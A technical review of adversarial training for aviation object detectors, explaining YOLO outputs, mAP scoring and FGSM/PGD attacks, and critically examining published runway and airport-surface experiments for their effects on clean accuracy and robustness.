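# Accuracy and latency costs of adversarially training aviation object detectors

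## Aircraft object detectors and how adversarial training changes them

An object detector is a program, today nearly always a neural network, that takes in an image and returns a list of the objects in it, each with a rectangular box, a label and a confidence score. Aircraft manufacturers and research institutes are building detectors that find runways, taxiway markings and other aircraft in images from onboard cameras, so that software can help crews land, taxi and keep clear of traffic. Slight changes to an image, chosen to cause a mistake, can often make a neural network miss an object that a person would see at once. Adversarial training is a common remedy in which engineers create such altered images during training and teach the network the right answers for them. This can reduce accuracy, increase computing time and possibly slow the detector, and these drawbacks affect every flight,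 including those without an attack.

### Three jobs for an onboard camera

On approach, the detector has to find the runway in images from a forward-facing camera. *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026), which presents a public set of about 110,000 simulated landing images, describes three stages. The detector draws a box around the runway. A second network locates the runway's corners and edges in the image cropped to that box. A geometric calculation then converts those points into the aircraft's position relative to the runway. Both later stages depend on the box, and according to *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025), the cropped image must contain the whole runway and still be small enough that resizing it does not introduce errors.

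The runway's apparent size also changes greatly during the approach. The approaches in LARD 2.0 run from 6,000 to 280 metres from the runway threshold. Through a camera with a 60-degree field of view and 1,024 pixels across, a 45-metre-wide runway is about 7 pixels wide at the start and about 140 at the end. Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues (2025) list this spread of sizes among the main difficulties in *LARD*, the original version of the data set, along with the need for short execution times.

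On the airport surface, the camera is used to find both the painted centreline that an aircraft follows along a taxiway and traffic (aircraft, tugs, fuel trucks and people). Box detectors work well for traffic, but a box around a long thin line gives a steering system very little information, so networks that track the centreline often output the aircraft's sideways offset and heading error instead.

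In flight, the detector looks for intruders, meaning other aircraft or drones that the camera aircraft must notice early enough to avoid. An intruder looks tiny for most of the time in which detecting it would help. Through the same camera, a light aircraft with an 11-metre wingspan covers about 5 pixels when it is 2 kilometres away.

### From pixels to a list of boxes

Recent runway systems commonly use detectors from the YOLO family, according to *Keyline Detection with YOLO* (Fritsch, Rügamer and Klushyn, 2026), a study of runway edges. YOLO ("You Only Look Once") is a one-stage detector, which means that it predicts all the boxes and labels in a single pass through the network. The original design, described in *You Only Look Once* (Redmon, Divvala and colleagues, 2015), divides the image into a 7 × 7 grid and predicts two boxes and one set of class probabilities for each cell, which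 gives 98 candidate boxes per image. Each box consists of five numbers: the centre's two coordinates, the width, the height, and a confidence value. The confidence should equal the overlap between the box and a real object, or zero where there is no object.

Later versions produce far more candidates and arrange the scores differently. For each candidate, YOLOv4 outputs the position of the box, the class label, and objectness, which is the probability that the box contains any object. *Adversarial Attack and Defense of YOLO Detectors in Autonomous Driving Scenarios* (Choi and Tian, 2022) treats these three outputs separately. YOLOv8 no longer has an independent objectness branch (*Student Classroom Behavior Recognition Based on Improved YOLOv8s*, 2026), so its class scores have to indicate both whether an object is present and what it is. The dense output of the newer YOLO26 holds 8,400 candidates,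 each with four numbers for the box and one score per class (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, *Ultralytics YOLO26*, 2026).

Several neighbouring candidates usually land on the same object, and non-maximum suppression (NMS) removes the duplicates after the network has run. It discards candidates with low scores, keeps the highest-scoring box that remains, deletes every other box that overlaps it by more than a set amount, and repeats the last two steps until no boxes are left to process. NMS takes longer when more candidates pass the score cutoff, so an attacker can slow a detector down as well as mislead it.

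Whether a YOLO detector needs non-maximum suppression (NMS) depends on its version. YOLOv8, which Bougacha and colleagues use in one of their runway benchmarks, relies on conventional NMS, according to *Ultralytics YOLO Evolution* (2025). YOLOv10 introduced a way to do without it, YOLO11 to YOLO13 returned to it for compatibility with existing deployment tools, and YOLO26 removed it again, according to *YOLO26 vs. YOLOv8* (2026). By default, YOLO26 outputs a fixed list of at most 300 detections. Jocher and colleagues keep the dense output with NMS as an option because it is usually slightly more accurate.

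### Scoring a detector

Evaluators judge a predicted box by its intersection over union (IoU) with the true box, which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Identical boxes have an IoU of 1, and boxes that don't overlap have an IoU of 0. A detection normally counts as correct if its IoU with a real object reaches 0.50 and no higher-scoring detection has already matched that object. Precision is the share of detections that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds.

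Suppose a small test set contains four runways and the detector returns five boxes, sorted here by confidence.

| Box | Confidence | IoU | Correct at 0.50? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.85 | yes | 1/1 = 1.00 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.70 | yes | 2/2 = 1.00 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.30 | no | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.60 | yes | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
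| 5 | 0.40 | 0.00 | no | 3/5 = 0.60 | 3/4 = 0.75 |

The detector found three of the four runways, so its recall is 0.75. Average precision (AP) summarizes the whole table as the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is 1.00 up to a recall of 0.50 and 0.75 from there to a recall of 0.75. It counts as zero beyond that, because the detector never finds the fourth runway. The area is 0.50 × 1.00 + 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.69. Mean average precision (mAP) is the average of AP over all classes. A runway detector has only one class, so its mAP equals its AP.

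The score depends heavily on the IoU threshold. At a threshold of 0.75, only the first box in the table still counts and AP falls to 0.25, although the detector's output has not changed. Many studies therefore average over ten thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95, a convention from COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. One YOLOv8 runway detector in LARD 2.0 scores 0.97 at a threshold of 0.50, 0.81 at 0.75, and 0.70 on the stricter averaged measure. mAP figures from two papers are directly comparable only if they use the same thresholds.

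A strict IoU threshold hurts the detection of small objects most. Redmon and colleagues pointed out that a small error lowers the IoU of a small box much more than that of a large one. If a 100 × 100 pixel box is off by 2 pixels both horizontally and vertically, its IoU is still 0.92. The same error on a 10 × 10 box gives an IoU of 0.47, and the detection counts as a miss.

### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

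An adversarial example is an input image x plus a perturbation δ that makes the network give a wrong output. In the most common setting the attacker may change every pixel, but none of them by more than a perturbation budget ε:

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The symbol on the left stands for the attacker's budget, the largest change allowed to any single pixel value. Images usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so researchers write budgets as fractions such as 8/255, or as 8. With a budget of 8/255, the attacker can change a value of 120 to anything from 112 to 128.

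*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a weighted sum to explain why such a small change can matter. A unit multiplies n inputs by n weights and adds up the results. If an attacker shifts every input by ε in the direction of the sign of its weight, the sum grows by ε · m · n, where m is the average size of a weight. Each shift is tiny, but the total grows with the number of inputs, and a colour image of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels has more than three million of them.

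The same reasoning leads to the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here θ denotes the network's weights, y the correct answer, and L the loss, a measure of the output's error that training tries to reduce. An attacker can use the gradient ∇ₓL to see whether raising a pixel's value would raise or lower the loss. FGSM keeps only the sign of that gradient and moves every pixel by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss.

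One large step works well only if the gradient at the original image is a good guide to the whole region around it. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps and computes the gradient afresh each time:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

The step size is α, and the projection Π clips any pixel change that exceeds the budget. Choi and Tian, for example, attack with ten steps of size 1 and budgets between 2 and 8. With a single step of size ε, PGD is the same as FGSM.

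Perturbation budgets (ε) from different papers are not always comparable. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection* (Winter, Martini et al., 2026) found that three attacks use ε differently. In EBAD, which makes detectors mislabel objects, ε limits the total change to the image. In CAA, another mislabelling attack, ε limits only the change at each step, so the total can be larger. OSFD, which disrupts a detector's output without targeting a particular error, changed pixels by up to 7 in the paper's run with ε = 5.

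### The min-max objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as two nested problems:

min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

In adversarial training, the inner problem is the attack, which searches for the permitted perturbation that maximizes the loss for one image and the current weights. The outer problem is training, which adjusts the weights to minimize that worst-case loss on average over the training images. In practice, the engineer runs FGSM or PGD on each image in a batch, computes the loss on the altered images with their original, correct labels, and updates the weights. Every attack step needs an extra gradient computation.

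If the worst-case loss were small for every image, no perturbation within the budget could fool the network. FGSM and PGD only estimate the worst case, so a better search might find a higher loss. Mądry and colleagues argue that PGD comes close to the worst case. They restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjecture from this that no gradient-based attack will do much better. Their evidence comes from classifiers of small images (MNIST's handwritten digits and CIFAR-10's thumbnail photographs), and the conjecture may not hold for detectors, which have thousands of outputs and more than one loss. They also found that a network needs considerably more capacity to resist strong attacks than to classify ordinary images correctly, which is a problem for detectors that must run on small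 onboard computers.

Implementations of adversarial training differ in how much clean data they keep. Mądry and colleagues replace the training images with attacked ones. Goodfellow and colleagues weight the losses on the clean and attacked images equally, and Choi and Tian add the two losses. Two studies that both report "adversarial training" may therefore have trained differently, which can affect accuracy on clean images.

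### Several losses to attack

A classifier gives one answer per image and has one loss. The loss of YOLOv4 is a sum:

L = L(objectness) + L(box position) + L(class)

An attacker can follow the gradient of any one of these loss terms, and the damage depends on which one. Attacking objectness can make the detector miss a real runway or report a false one. Attacking box position can shift the box until the runway's corners fall outside the crop. Attacking the class term can make the detector label a fuel truck as an aircraft.

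Zhang and Wang (2019), in *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection*, studied how the class and position terms interact. The two tasks share most of the network, so an attack on one also damages the other. But their gradients disagree for some pixels, where the change that most harms the labels is not the one that most harms the boxes, so the terms can interfere with each other if the attacker simply adds them. Zhang and Wang therefore build one adversarial image from the class loss and another from the position loss, and train on whichever raises the total loss more.

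Choi and Tian add a third candidate attack, derived from the objectness loss. They argue that objectness attacks lie between the other two kinds and so are more likely to harm everything at once. They support this partly with a two-dimensional map of attacked versions of an image, made with t-SNE, a technique that distorts distances. They concede that a gap between two groups on the map does not rule out an attack that serves both aims. Their measured attack results are better evidence.

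A YOLOv8-type runway detector has one class and no objectness score, so the class score is its only signal that a runway is present. An attack on the class loss can therefore make the detector miss the runway, an effect that would come from an objectness attack on YOLOv4. Findings about which loss is most dangerous to attack on YOLOv4 may not apply to newer detectors.

### Online training and pre-generated attacks

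The term "adversarial training" refers to two different procedures. In online adversarial training, the engineer regenerates the adversarial images against the network's current weights as it learns. Goodfellow and colleagues already worked this way. Zhang and Wang, and Choi and Tian, do the same for detectors, generating new attacks for every batch.

Winter and colleagues use the other procedure, training on pre-generated attacks. They took detectors already trained on COCO and made adversarial versions of a second photograph collection, most of them by attacking the same detector before adversarial training. They then fine-tuned the detectors on those fixed images, for 50 passes through the data with YOLOv3 and 20 with Faster R-CNN, a two-stage detector. The main advantage is that training can include elaborate attacks that are far too slow to repeat for every batch. The image-specific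 attacks in their benchmark take between 17 and 84 seconds per image. A fixed set can also mix attacks with different aims.

Training on a fixed set of adversarial images solves the inner problem of the min-max objective only once, for the network's starting weights. As training changes the weights, the stored images may end up far from the worst case. The detector can then become good at the patterns it has seen but remain vulnerable to new attacks on the defended network. Testers have to build such attacks to check for this, because high scores on the stored kinds of attack don't rule it out.

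### What to measure

Adversarial training can affect a detector's clean accuracy, recall on small targets, training compute and detection time. Clean accuracy is performance on unaltered images, usually reported as mAP. Recall on small targets needs to be measured separately because an overall mAP can hide losses on distant runways and intruders that cover only a few pixels. Those objects are hard to learn even without attacks. Jocher and colleagues explain that in many YOLO versions, an object smaller than the spacing of the finest grid can end up with no candidate box assigned to it, so it contributes nothing to training. Training compute is the extra computation needed to generate the attacks. Detection time is the delay on the aircraft. Adversarial training changes a network's weights but not its architecture, so a pass through the network should take as long as before. However, the number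 of candidates that reach NMS can change, which can affect detection time.

Accuracy losses can be given in percentage points or as a percentage of the original score, and the two are easy to confuse. In the benchmark of Winter and colleagues, YOLOv3 scores 75.8 mAP on unaltered images after ordinary fine-tuning and 73.5 after fine-tuning on OSFD images, a loss of 2.3 points or 3.0 percent. The same paper gives other results as relative drops. The undefended YOLOv3 loses 91.3 percent of its mAP under OSFD, a fall of 69.2 points from 75.8 to 6.6.

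For a safety system, even the correct unit can understate a loss. If recall on runways falls from 98 to 96 percent, the loss is 2 percentage points, or roughly 2 percent in relative terms, but the number of missed runways doubles from two to four in every hundred.

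## Runway detection: the federated training experiment on landing images

*Federated Adversarial Learning for Robust Autonomous Landing Runway Detection* (Li, Angelov and colleagues, ICANN 2024) describes the main published experiment in which a runway detector learns from attacked landing images. The detector has an average error of 19.5 percent on clean synthetic images and 21.4 percent on attacked ones. The paper gives no clean-image score for the same network trained without attacks, so the experiment cannot show how much adversarial training reduced accuracy.

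### The landing images

The experiment uses the original LARD data set. The training set has 14,433 synthetic images of 2,448 × 2,648 pixels, which Ducoffe and colleagues rendered with Google Earth Studio along simulated approaches to 32 runways at 16 airports. The test set has 2,221 synthetic images of 79 runways at 40 airports that do not appear in training, and 103 frames from videos of real landings. Annotators marked the runway's four corners by hand in the real frames, and a program calculated them for the synthetic images from the known camera position. Some of the real frames show runways that also appear in the training images, so users can test how a detector trained on synthetic images performs on real images of the same runways.

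Each synthetic image shows clear daylight and only one possible landing runway, which is fully visible. Six numbers describe the aircraft's position and attitude in each image. The distance is measured to the aiming point, 300 metres beyond the start of the runway.

| Quantity | Range in LARD |
|---|---|
| Distance along the runway's axis | 0.08 to 3 nautical miles |
| Vertical path angle | −2.2° to −3.8° |
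| Lateral path angle | −4° to 4° |
| Yaw | −10° to 10° |
| Pitch | −8° to 0° |
| Roll | −10° to 10° |

Li and colleagues score their network on these six quantities, which makes their results hard to compare with those of other runway detectors.

### Five clients and a mostly frozen network

In federated learning, several parties ("clients") each train a copy of the same network on their own data and send only the changed weights to a central server, which averages them. Airlines could in principle train a shared detector this way without exchanging flight footage. Li and colleagues give each of five clients 2,800 randomly chosen LARD images and keep the remaining 433 images for validation. Random selection gives each client roughly 88 images of each of the 32 runways, so the five data sets are nearly alike. Airlines that fly different routes would have much less similar data, which usually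 makes federated learning harder.

The network is ViT-L/16, a large vision transformer that cuts an image into patches of 16 × 16 pixels and learns how the patches relate to each other. Li and colleagues first train it on 35,000 road images with lane markings, because they consider lanes and runways similar at the level of visual features. They then freeze its 307 million weights. During the training on runways, the clients adjust only the output layer and small scale-and-shift layers, which they insert after the network's main operations:

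x′ = γ ⊙ x + β

Here x is the list of features that an operation outputs, ⊙ multiplies two lists element by element, and the clients learn the scale γ and the shift β. If that operation computes x = Wz + b, scaling and shifting its output gives (γ ⊙ W)z + (γ ⊙ b + β), which has the same form. An engineer can therefore merge the new layers into the frozen weights after training, so the finished network has no extra parameters.

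Each client trains about 1.5 million parameters, or half a percent of the network. Li and colleagues list 7.4 million for their method, which appears to be the total over all five clients, since their count for full fine-tuning also grows fivefold, from 307.1 to 1,535.5 million, when they add federated learning. After each round, the server averages the clients' parameter values, weighted by number of images, so clients with equal shares each count for one fifth.

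### Pairing clean and attacked images

Li and colleagues call the adversarial part of their method "adversarial feature learning". Each client makes attacked copies of its clean images and trains on the pairs. The two kinds of image go through different normalisation layers, which rescale a network's features to a common range. Clean images go through batch normalisation, which uses the average and spread of the features in the current batch. Attacked images have different statistics, so a shared estimate would suit neither kind. Attacked images instead go through random normalisation aggregation (RNA), which picks at random among several kinds of normalisation.

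The printed loss for one client with N image pairs is

L = (1/N) Σ ‖ (γ_cl ⊙ x + β_cl) − (γ_adv ⊙ a + β_adv) ‖²

where x stands for a clean sample and a for its attacked copy, each with its own scale and shift. Minimising this loss pulls the two sets of features together, so that an attack changes less of what later layers receive.

Unlike the min-max objective, this formula does not include the correct answer. It would fall to zero if both scales were zero and the two shifts were equal, but the network would then ignore the image. The actual training must therefore have included another term that compares the output with the true runway. Li and colleagues mention cross-entropy, a standard classification loss, as an example of a client's loss, but they do not give a complete formula. The balance between these terms probably has a large influence on clean accuracy, and readers cannot reproduce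 it from the paper.

The attacked images come from seven attack algorithms: FGSM, PGD, the basic iterative method (BIM), Carlini-Wagner, DeepFool, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack, and SSAH. BIM, like PGD, repeats small gradient steps, while SSAH alters an image's fine detail. Some of these attacks were designed for classifiers. DeepFool, for example, looks for the nearest boundary between two classes, and Li and colleagues don't explain how it works on a network they score on distances and angles.

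The published algorithm takes the attacked images as input and has no step that regenerates them as the weights change. This suggests that the group generated the attacks before training, although it does not say which network it attacked to make them.

### Reported errors

On clean images, Li and colleagues' network has an error of 19.5 percent on the synthetic test set and 26.3 percent on the real frames. Of the eight other methods they trained on the same data, the best, CS-ResNet, has errors of 22.8 and 31.9 percent, and the rest have errors between 24.8 and 29.5 percent on the synthetic images. The comparison is weak because none of the eight is a YOLO detector, CS-ResNet comes from a paper on finding runways in radar images, and another comes from work on judging visibility in airport images.

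The seven attacks turn the 2,221 synthetic test images into 15,547 attacked ones, and the 103 real frames into 721. The network's average error is 21.4 percent on the attacked synthetic images and 29.0 percent on the attacked real ones. Without any attack, its error is 6.8 points higher on real images than on synthetic ones, more than three times the increase that the attacks cause on synthetic images.

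Li and colleagues also switched the three parts of the method on and off and measured the error on attacked images each time.

| Adversarial feature learning | Federated learning | Scale-and-shift layers | Error, synthetic (%) | Error, real (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 52.5 | 59.1 |
| yes | no | no | 31.6 | 38.3 |
| no | yes | no | 44.2 | 50.7 |
| no | no | yes | 52.3 | 59.0 |
| no | yes | yes | 43.9 | 48.5 |
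| yes | no | yes | 34.8 | 42.6 |
| yes | yes | no | 21.5 | 29.5 |
| yes | yes | yes | 21.4 | 29.0 |

Adversarial feature learning brings the largest improvement. It cuts the error on attacked synthetic images by 20.9 points on its own and by 22.5 points when added to the other two parts. The scale-and-shift layers hardly change the error in most rows, but they leave the clients with far fewer parameters to train and send.

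Federated learning lowers the error from 31.6 to 21.5 percent when adversarial feature learning is in use. This gain is harder to explain, because dividing a data set among five clients and averaging the results rarely beats training on all the data at once. The versions without federated learning may have trained on a single client's 2,800 images, while the federated versions benefited from all 14,000. If so, about ten points of the improvement come from having five times as much data. Li and colleagues attribute the gain to the variety of the clients' data, which would fit this explanation, but they do not say how many images the other versions used.

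Error on attacked synthetic images also falls as the backbone gets larger, from 26.6 percent with the smallest transformer tested (22 million parameters) to 23.0 percent with a mid-sized one (86.5 million) and 21.4 percent with ViT-L/16. This agrees with the finding of Mądry and colleagues that robust networks need more capacity. However, the network with the best result is far larger than the small YOLO models that other groups choose for onboard use. Li and colleagues report no running time, training time or input size, although input size affects both the computation needed for training and the visibility of distant runways.

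### What "detection error" measures

The 19.5 percent error is an average over the six position and attitude quantities, not the share of runways the network misses. Li and colleagues do not say how they converted metres and degrees into percentages.

Dividing each error by the true value would turn small errors in yaw or roll into enormous percentages, because the true values are often close to zero. Dividing by the range of each quantity in LARD would avoid this. If the percentages were calculated that way, an error of 19.5 percent in every quantity would mean being wrong by about 1,050 metres in distance, 3.9 degrees in yaw and 0.3 degrees in vertical path angle. With either method, averaging the six quantities can hide an important change, because an attack that badly affected only the distance estimate would raise the average by only a sixth of the increase in distance error.

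The scores on real frames have a further problem, because LARD has no position or attitude data for them. Ducoffe and colleagues took the frames from online videos without camera details, and they give only the time to landing, not the distance. Li and colleagues must have obtained the six true values some other way to calculate an error of 26.3 percent, but they do not describe how.

The paper shows some boxes drawn around runways in images attacked with FGSM, and these fit better after adversarial training. But it doesn't report recall, false-detection rate or mAP, so its results are little help in judging how often an attack would make a detector miss the runway.

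### The missing clean score

Measuring how much adversarial training raises error on unaltered images requires testing two versions of the same network on them, one trained with attacks and one without. Li and colleagues had both versions but published the error on unaltered images only for the full method. On attacked synthetic images, the full method has an error of 21.4 percent, against 43.9 percent for the version with federated learning and scale-and-shift layers but no adversarial feature learning.

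The published results are compatible with adversarial training having either raised or lowered the clean error. If the version without adversarial feature learning had a clean error of 17 percent, adversarial training raised it by 2.5 points. If that version's clean error was 22 percent, adversarial training lowered it, and the attacked images served as useful extra training data. Comparison with the eight other methods can't settle this because they have different architectures, and a better architecture could easily outweigh any accuracy lost to adversarial training.

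Without the undefended network's clean error, it is also hard to judge how strong the attacks were. The network's 52.5 percent error under attack would be alarming if its clean error was 20 percent, but much less so if it was 45 percent.

### Attack strength and normalisation at test time

Li and colleagues do not state a perturbation budget for any of the seven attacks. An error of 21.4 percent would be impressive if the attacker could change each colour value by 8 out of 255, but unremarkable if the limit was a small fraction of 1. They also used the same attack algorithms to generate the training and test images, which tends to overstate protection. They motivate the work partly by the danger that an attacker might tamper with a client's data, but no experiment includes a malicious client that sends harmful updates to the server.

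The separate normalisation is a problem at test time because an onboard computer cannot determine whether someone has altered an image. A deployed detector must therefore send every image through the same layers. The paper does not specify which layers the group used in testing. If clean images went through batch normalisation and attacked images through RNA, then the errors of 19.5 and 21.4 percent both depend on sorting the images in a way no aircraft could. If all images went through RNA, the clean error already includes any error that RNA adds on clean images. The scale-and-shift layers have the same problem. Clean and attacked images have separate scales and shifts, so folding them into the frozen weights would produce two different networks.

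In the group's own comparison of normalisation methods, the average error on attacked images is 27.5 percent with batch normalisation for both kinds of image and 25.9 percent with RNA for both. The chosen combination has the lowest error in the comparison, at 23.4 percent.

That last figure does not match the main results, however. Li and colleagues say that each value in the comparison averages all 16,268 attacked images, real and synthetic. The headline errors of 21.4 percent on 15,547 synthetic images and 29.0 percent on 721 real ones would give

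(15,547 × 21.4 + 721 × 29.0) / 16,268 ≈ 21.7 percent

The simple average of the two errors is 25.2 percent, which does not explain the difference either. The 1.7-point discrepancy is nearly as large as the 1.9-point gap between the clean and attacked errors on synthetic images. The learning rate is also supposed to drop after 500 and 1,000 passes through the data, but the pre-training lasts only 300. These inconsistencies make differences of one or two points too uncertain to use, but they don't invalidate the large effect of adversarial feature learning.

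### Undefended runway detectors

Ordinary YOLO detectors do very well on LARD without attacks. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* reports that small versions of YOLOv5 and YOLOv6 score 96.9 and 98.1 mAP on test images from the original data set. The Lancaster network's 19.5 percent error is a different measure, so comparing it with these scores doesn't show that the Lancaster network is worse.

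In the same study, YOLOv5's score fell from 96.9 to 0.8 when a detection counted as correct only if the box also contained the entire runway, which mAP does not require. Enlarging every box by about 9 pixels per side on average raised the score to 56.9. The next stage of a landing system needs the whole runway in the crop, so adversarial training could do harm by making the boxes slightly too tight, even if mAP stayed the same. Measuring how much adversarial training reduces accuracy on clean runway images would therefore require this stricter score as well as mAP.

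LARD 2.0 is a harder test. Bougacha and colleagues drew its images from three sources based on satellite imagery and two flight simulators. The images cover 260 airports, most of them with several runways, and about half of the airports are reserved for testing. A YOLOv8 detector trained only on runways that the aircraft was in a position to land on still scored 0.967 at an IoU threshold of 0.50. Another YOLOv8, also trained to report runways slightly outside the limits for landing, scored 0.870 on the first kind of runway because the evaluation counted many of its extra detections as false. Changing the labelling rule thus lowered the score by almost ten points without any attack or defence. Comparisons of detectors with and without adversarial training therefore need to use the same labelling rule.

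The source of the training images also affects accuracy. Bougacha and colleagues trained eleven YOLO11 detectors on different mixtures of the five sources. The detector trained on all five had the best average score, and the one trained only on X-Plane simulator images did poorly on every other source. They did not test any attacks. The Lancaster study is the only example of adversarial training in their review of research that uses LARD.

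### Attacks on runway detectors since 2024

Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026), in *LipSSD*, attacked detectors trained on LARD 2.0 and measured mAP, which the Lancaster study did not do. They defended the detectors by limiting how strongly the network can react to a change in the image, and trained no runway detector on attacked images. A network g with a Lipschitz constant of L satisfies

‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖₂ ≤ L ‖δ‖₂

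for every image x and perturbation δ. The symbol ‖·‖₂ stands for the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If each layer has a constant of at most 1, the whole chain of layers does too. Lébé and colleagues rebuilt most layers of two one-stage detectors, SSD and FCOS, to approximate this, but left the final layers that predict the box positions unconstrained.

Their attacks had a total budget of ‖δ‖₂ = 1, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1, which is tiny for images of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels. Spread evenly, it would change each colour value by about 0.14 on a scale of 0 to 255. Concentrated on an area of 100 × 100 pixels around the runway, it would change each value there by about 1.5. Lébé and colleagues built the attacks with full knowledge of each network and tested them on 1,000 randomly chosen images, whereas the clean scores in the table cover the whole test set. All figures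 are mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.50, in percent.

| Detector | Clean | Attack on class loss | Attack on position loss | Attack that invents runways | Attack that removes runways |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD, ordinary | 95.1 | 2.6 | 1.6 | 4.3 | 16.0 |
| SSD, constrained | 94.8 | 22.4 | 20.3 | 45.8 | 47.7 |
| FCOS, ordinary | 96.5 | 16.0 | 2.2 | 7.5 | 5.2 |
| FCOS, constrained | 88.8 | 67.1 | 37.4 | 87.7 | 82.4 |

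Both undefended detectors are almost perfect on clean images but nearly fail under these attacks, so high clean accuracy on LARD does not indicate resistance to attack.

The constraint lowers SSD's clean accuracy on runways by only 0.3 points. It lowers FCOS's by 7.7 points, but FCOS gains far more robustness. On Pascal VOC, a collection of everyday photographs with 20 classes, the same change to SSD lowers clean mAP from 78.7 to 56.6. A task with a single, fairly uniform class may leave a detector more room to become robust without losing accuracy. If that also holds for adversarial training, it could reduce clean accuracy less on runways than on photographs. But this is an inference from a different defence, and the FCOS result shows that the loss can be substantial on runways too.

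Lébé and colleagues combined their constraint with adversarial training only on Pascal VOC, where adversarial training alone lowered the ordinary SSD's clean mAP from 78.7 to 64.1.

The closest work on a YOLO runway detector also used a different kind of training. According to Lébé and colleagues, Nirala and Sarkar (2025) modified YOLOv2 and trained it with interval bound propagation. This method calculates a guaranteed limit on how far a perturbation can shift the network's outputs, then trains against that limit instead of an actual attack. Unlike adversarial training, it can prove that no perturbation within the budget will cause a failure. The detector worked on LARD crops of only 128 × 128 pixels, and Lébé and colleagues do not think such methods can be applied to large detectors and data sets yet.

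## Airport surface and taxiing: experiments with YOLOv5s and centreline networks

Tang and Li (2024), in *Robust Airport Surface Object Detection Based on Graph Neural Network*, trained YOLOv5s, a small YOLO model, to find aircraft and vehicles in airport video. They tested it on clean images after training with and without attacks, a comparison that the runway study lacks. With adversarial training, its measured mAP rose from 78.6 to 83.3 percent on clean images and from 31.5 to 45.7 percent under attack. The gain under attack is probably real, but the test set is too small to tell whether clean accuracy rose, fell or stayed the same.

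### One gradient step against box position

The study, from Beihang University in Beijing and a state air traffic laboratory in Nanjing, concerns surveillance cameras that airport staff use to track aircraft and vehicles. Its results apply only indirectly to a camera mounted low on a moving aircraft, which sees other traffic head-on.

Tang and Li alter each training image with a single FGSM step that increases the error in box position. They then run the same network on the altered image, keep the original correct boxes, and add the two losses:

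L = L(clean) + 0.2 · L(attacked)

The attacked images carry one sixth of the total weight, compared with half in Goodfellow and colleagues' method, so this is a mild form of online adversarial training.

For testing, the pair attack the position loss again, this time with five steps of PGD. They don't state the perturbation budget for training or testing. They report no attack on the class loss or on YOLOv5's objectness score, although an attacker who wanted to hide an aircraft from the detector would probably target objectness.

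The second change to the detector is a graph block, which Tang and Li designed to improve accuracy, not as a defence. It links each position in one of the network's internal feature maps to 12 nearby positions and combines their information, including the distance and direction to each. The block adds computation, but Tang and Li do not time it.

Tang and Li built the airport set from internet videos, keeping every fifth frame and labelling the frames by hand. It has 143 images with 187 aircraft and 56 vehicles. They also used LEVIR, a public set of about 3,800 Google Earth images with labelled planes, ships and storage tanks. All the detectors started from random weights. Engineers normally start from a network pretrained on a large photograph collection, so the random start made training on the small airport set unusually hard.

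### Scores with and without adversarial training

The table gives mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.50, in percent.

| Detector | Airport, clean | Airport, attacked | LEVIR, clean | LEVIR, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5s | 78.6 | 31.5 | 93.7 | 49.2 |
| YOLOv5s, adversarial training | 83.3 | 45.7 | 94.3 | 76.0 |
| YOLOv5s, graph block | 83.2 | 20.3 | 95.8 | 48.6 |
| YOLOv5s, both | 83.6 | 50.8 | 94.5 | 77.3 |

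Adversarial training raised the score under attack in all four comparisons, by 14 to 31 points. The graph block alone did not improve robustness, and on the airport images it lowered the undefended detector's mAP under attack by 11.2 points. It helped slightly under attack only when combined with adversarial training.

Adversarial training raised the plain detector's accuracy on clean images by 4.7 points on the airport set and 0.6 on LEVIR. The detector with the graph block gained 0.4 points on the airport set but lost 1.3 on LEVIR.

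The pattern is different under the stricter average over IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95. On the airport images, the plain detector gained only 0.7 points by this measure, while the detector with the graph block gained 4.8. Which detector benefits depends on the measure, which suggests that adversarial training does not have a steady effect on clean accuracy.

The undefended YOLOv5s also looks like an outlier. Its clean airport score is 78.6, while the other five detectors in the comparison, including a larger undefended YOLOv5, score between 82.5 and 83.6. Elsewhere in the paper, the same undefended YOLOv5s has a clean score of 76.8. Much of the apparent benefit of adversarial training may be due to this one weak baseline.

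Tang and Li also increased the number of attack steps on LEVIR from five to ten. The mAP of the detector with both changes fell from 77.3 to 68.3, and that of the undefended detector with the graph block fell from 48.6 to 32.0. The defence still helps, but the attack had clearly not reached full strength after five steps, so 77.3 overstates the protection. Reducing the weight of the attacked images from 0.2 to 0.1 changed the clean score by only 0.2 points and the ten-step score by 1.6.

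### What 19 aircraft can show

Tang and Li split the airport images 8:1:1 into training, validation and test sets, so the test set has about 14 images, with roughly 19 aircraft and 6 vehicles. Each missed aircraft lowers recall on aircraft by 1/19, or 5.3 percentage points.

Because mAP averages over the aircraft and vehicle classes, the effect of one more correct detection depends on its class. Detecting one more aircraft can raise mAP by up to 2.6 points, and detecting one more vehicle can raise it by up to about 8. A single vehicle could account for the whole 4.7-point gain in clean mAP.

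The standard error of a recall r measured on n independent objects is

√( r (1 − r) / n )

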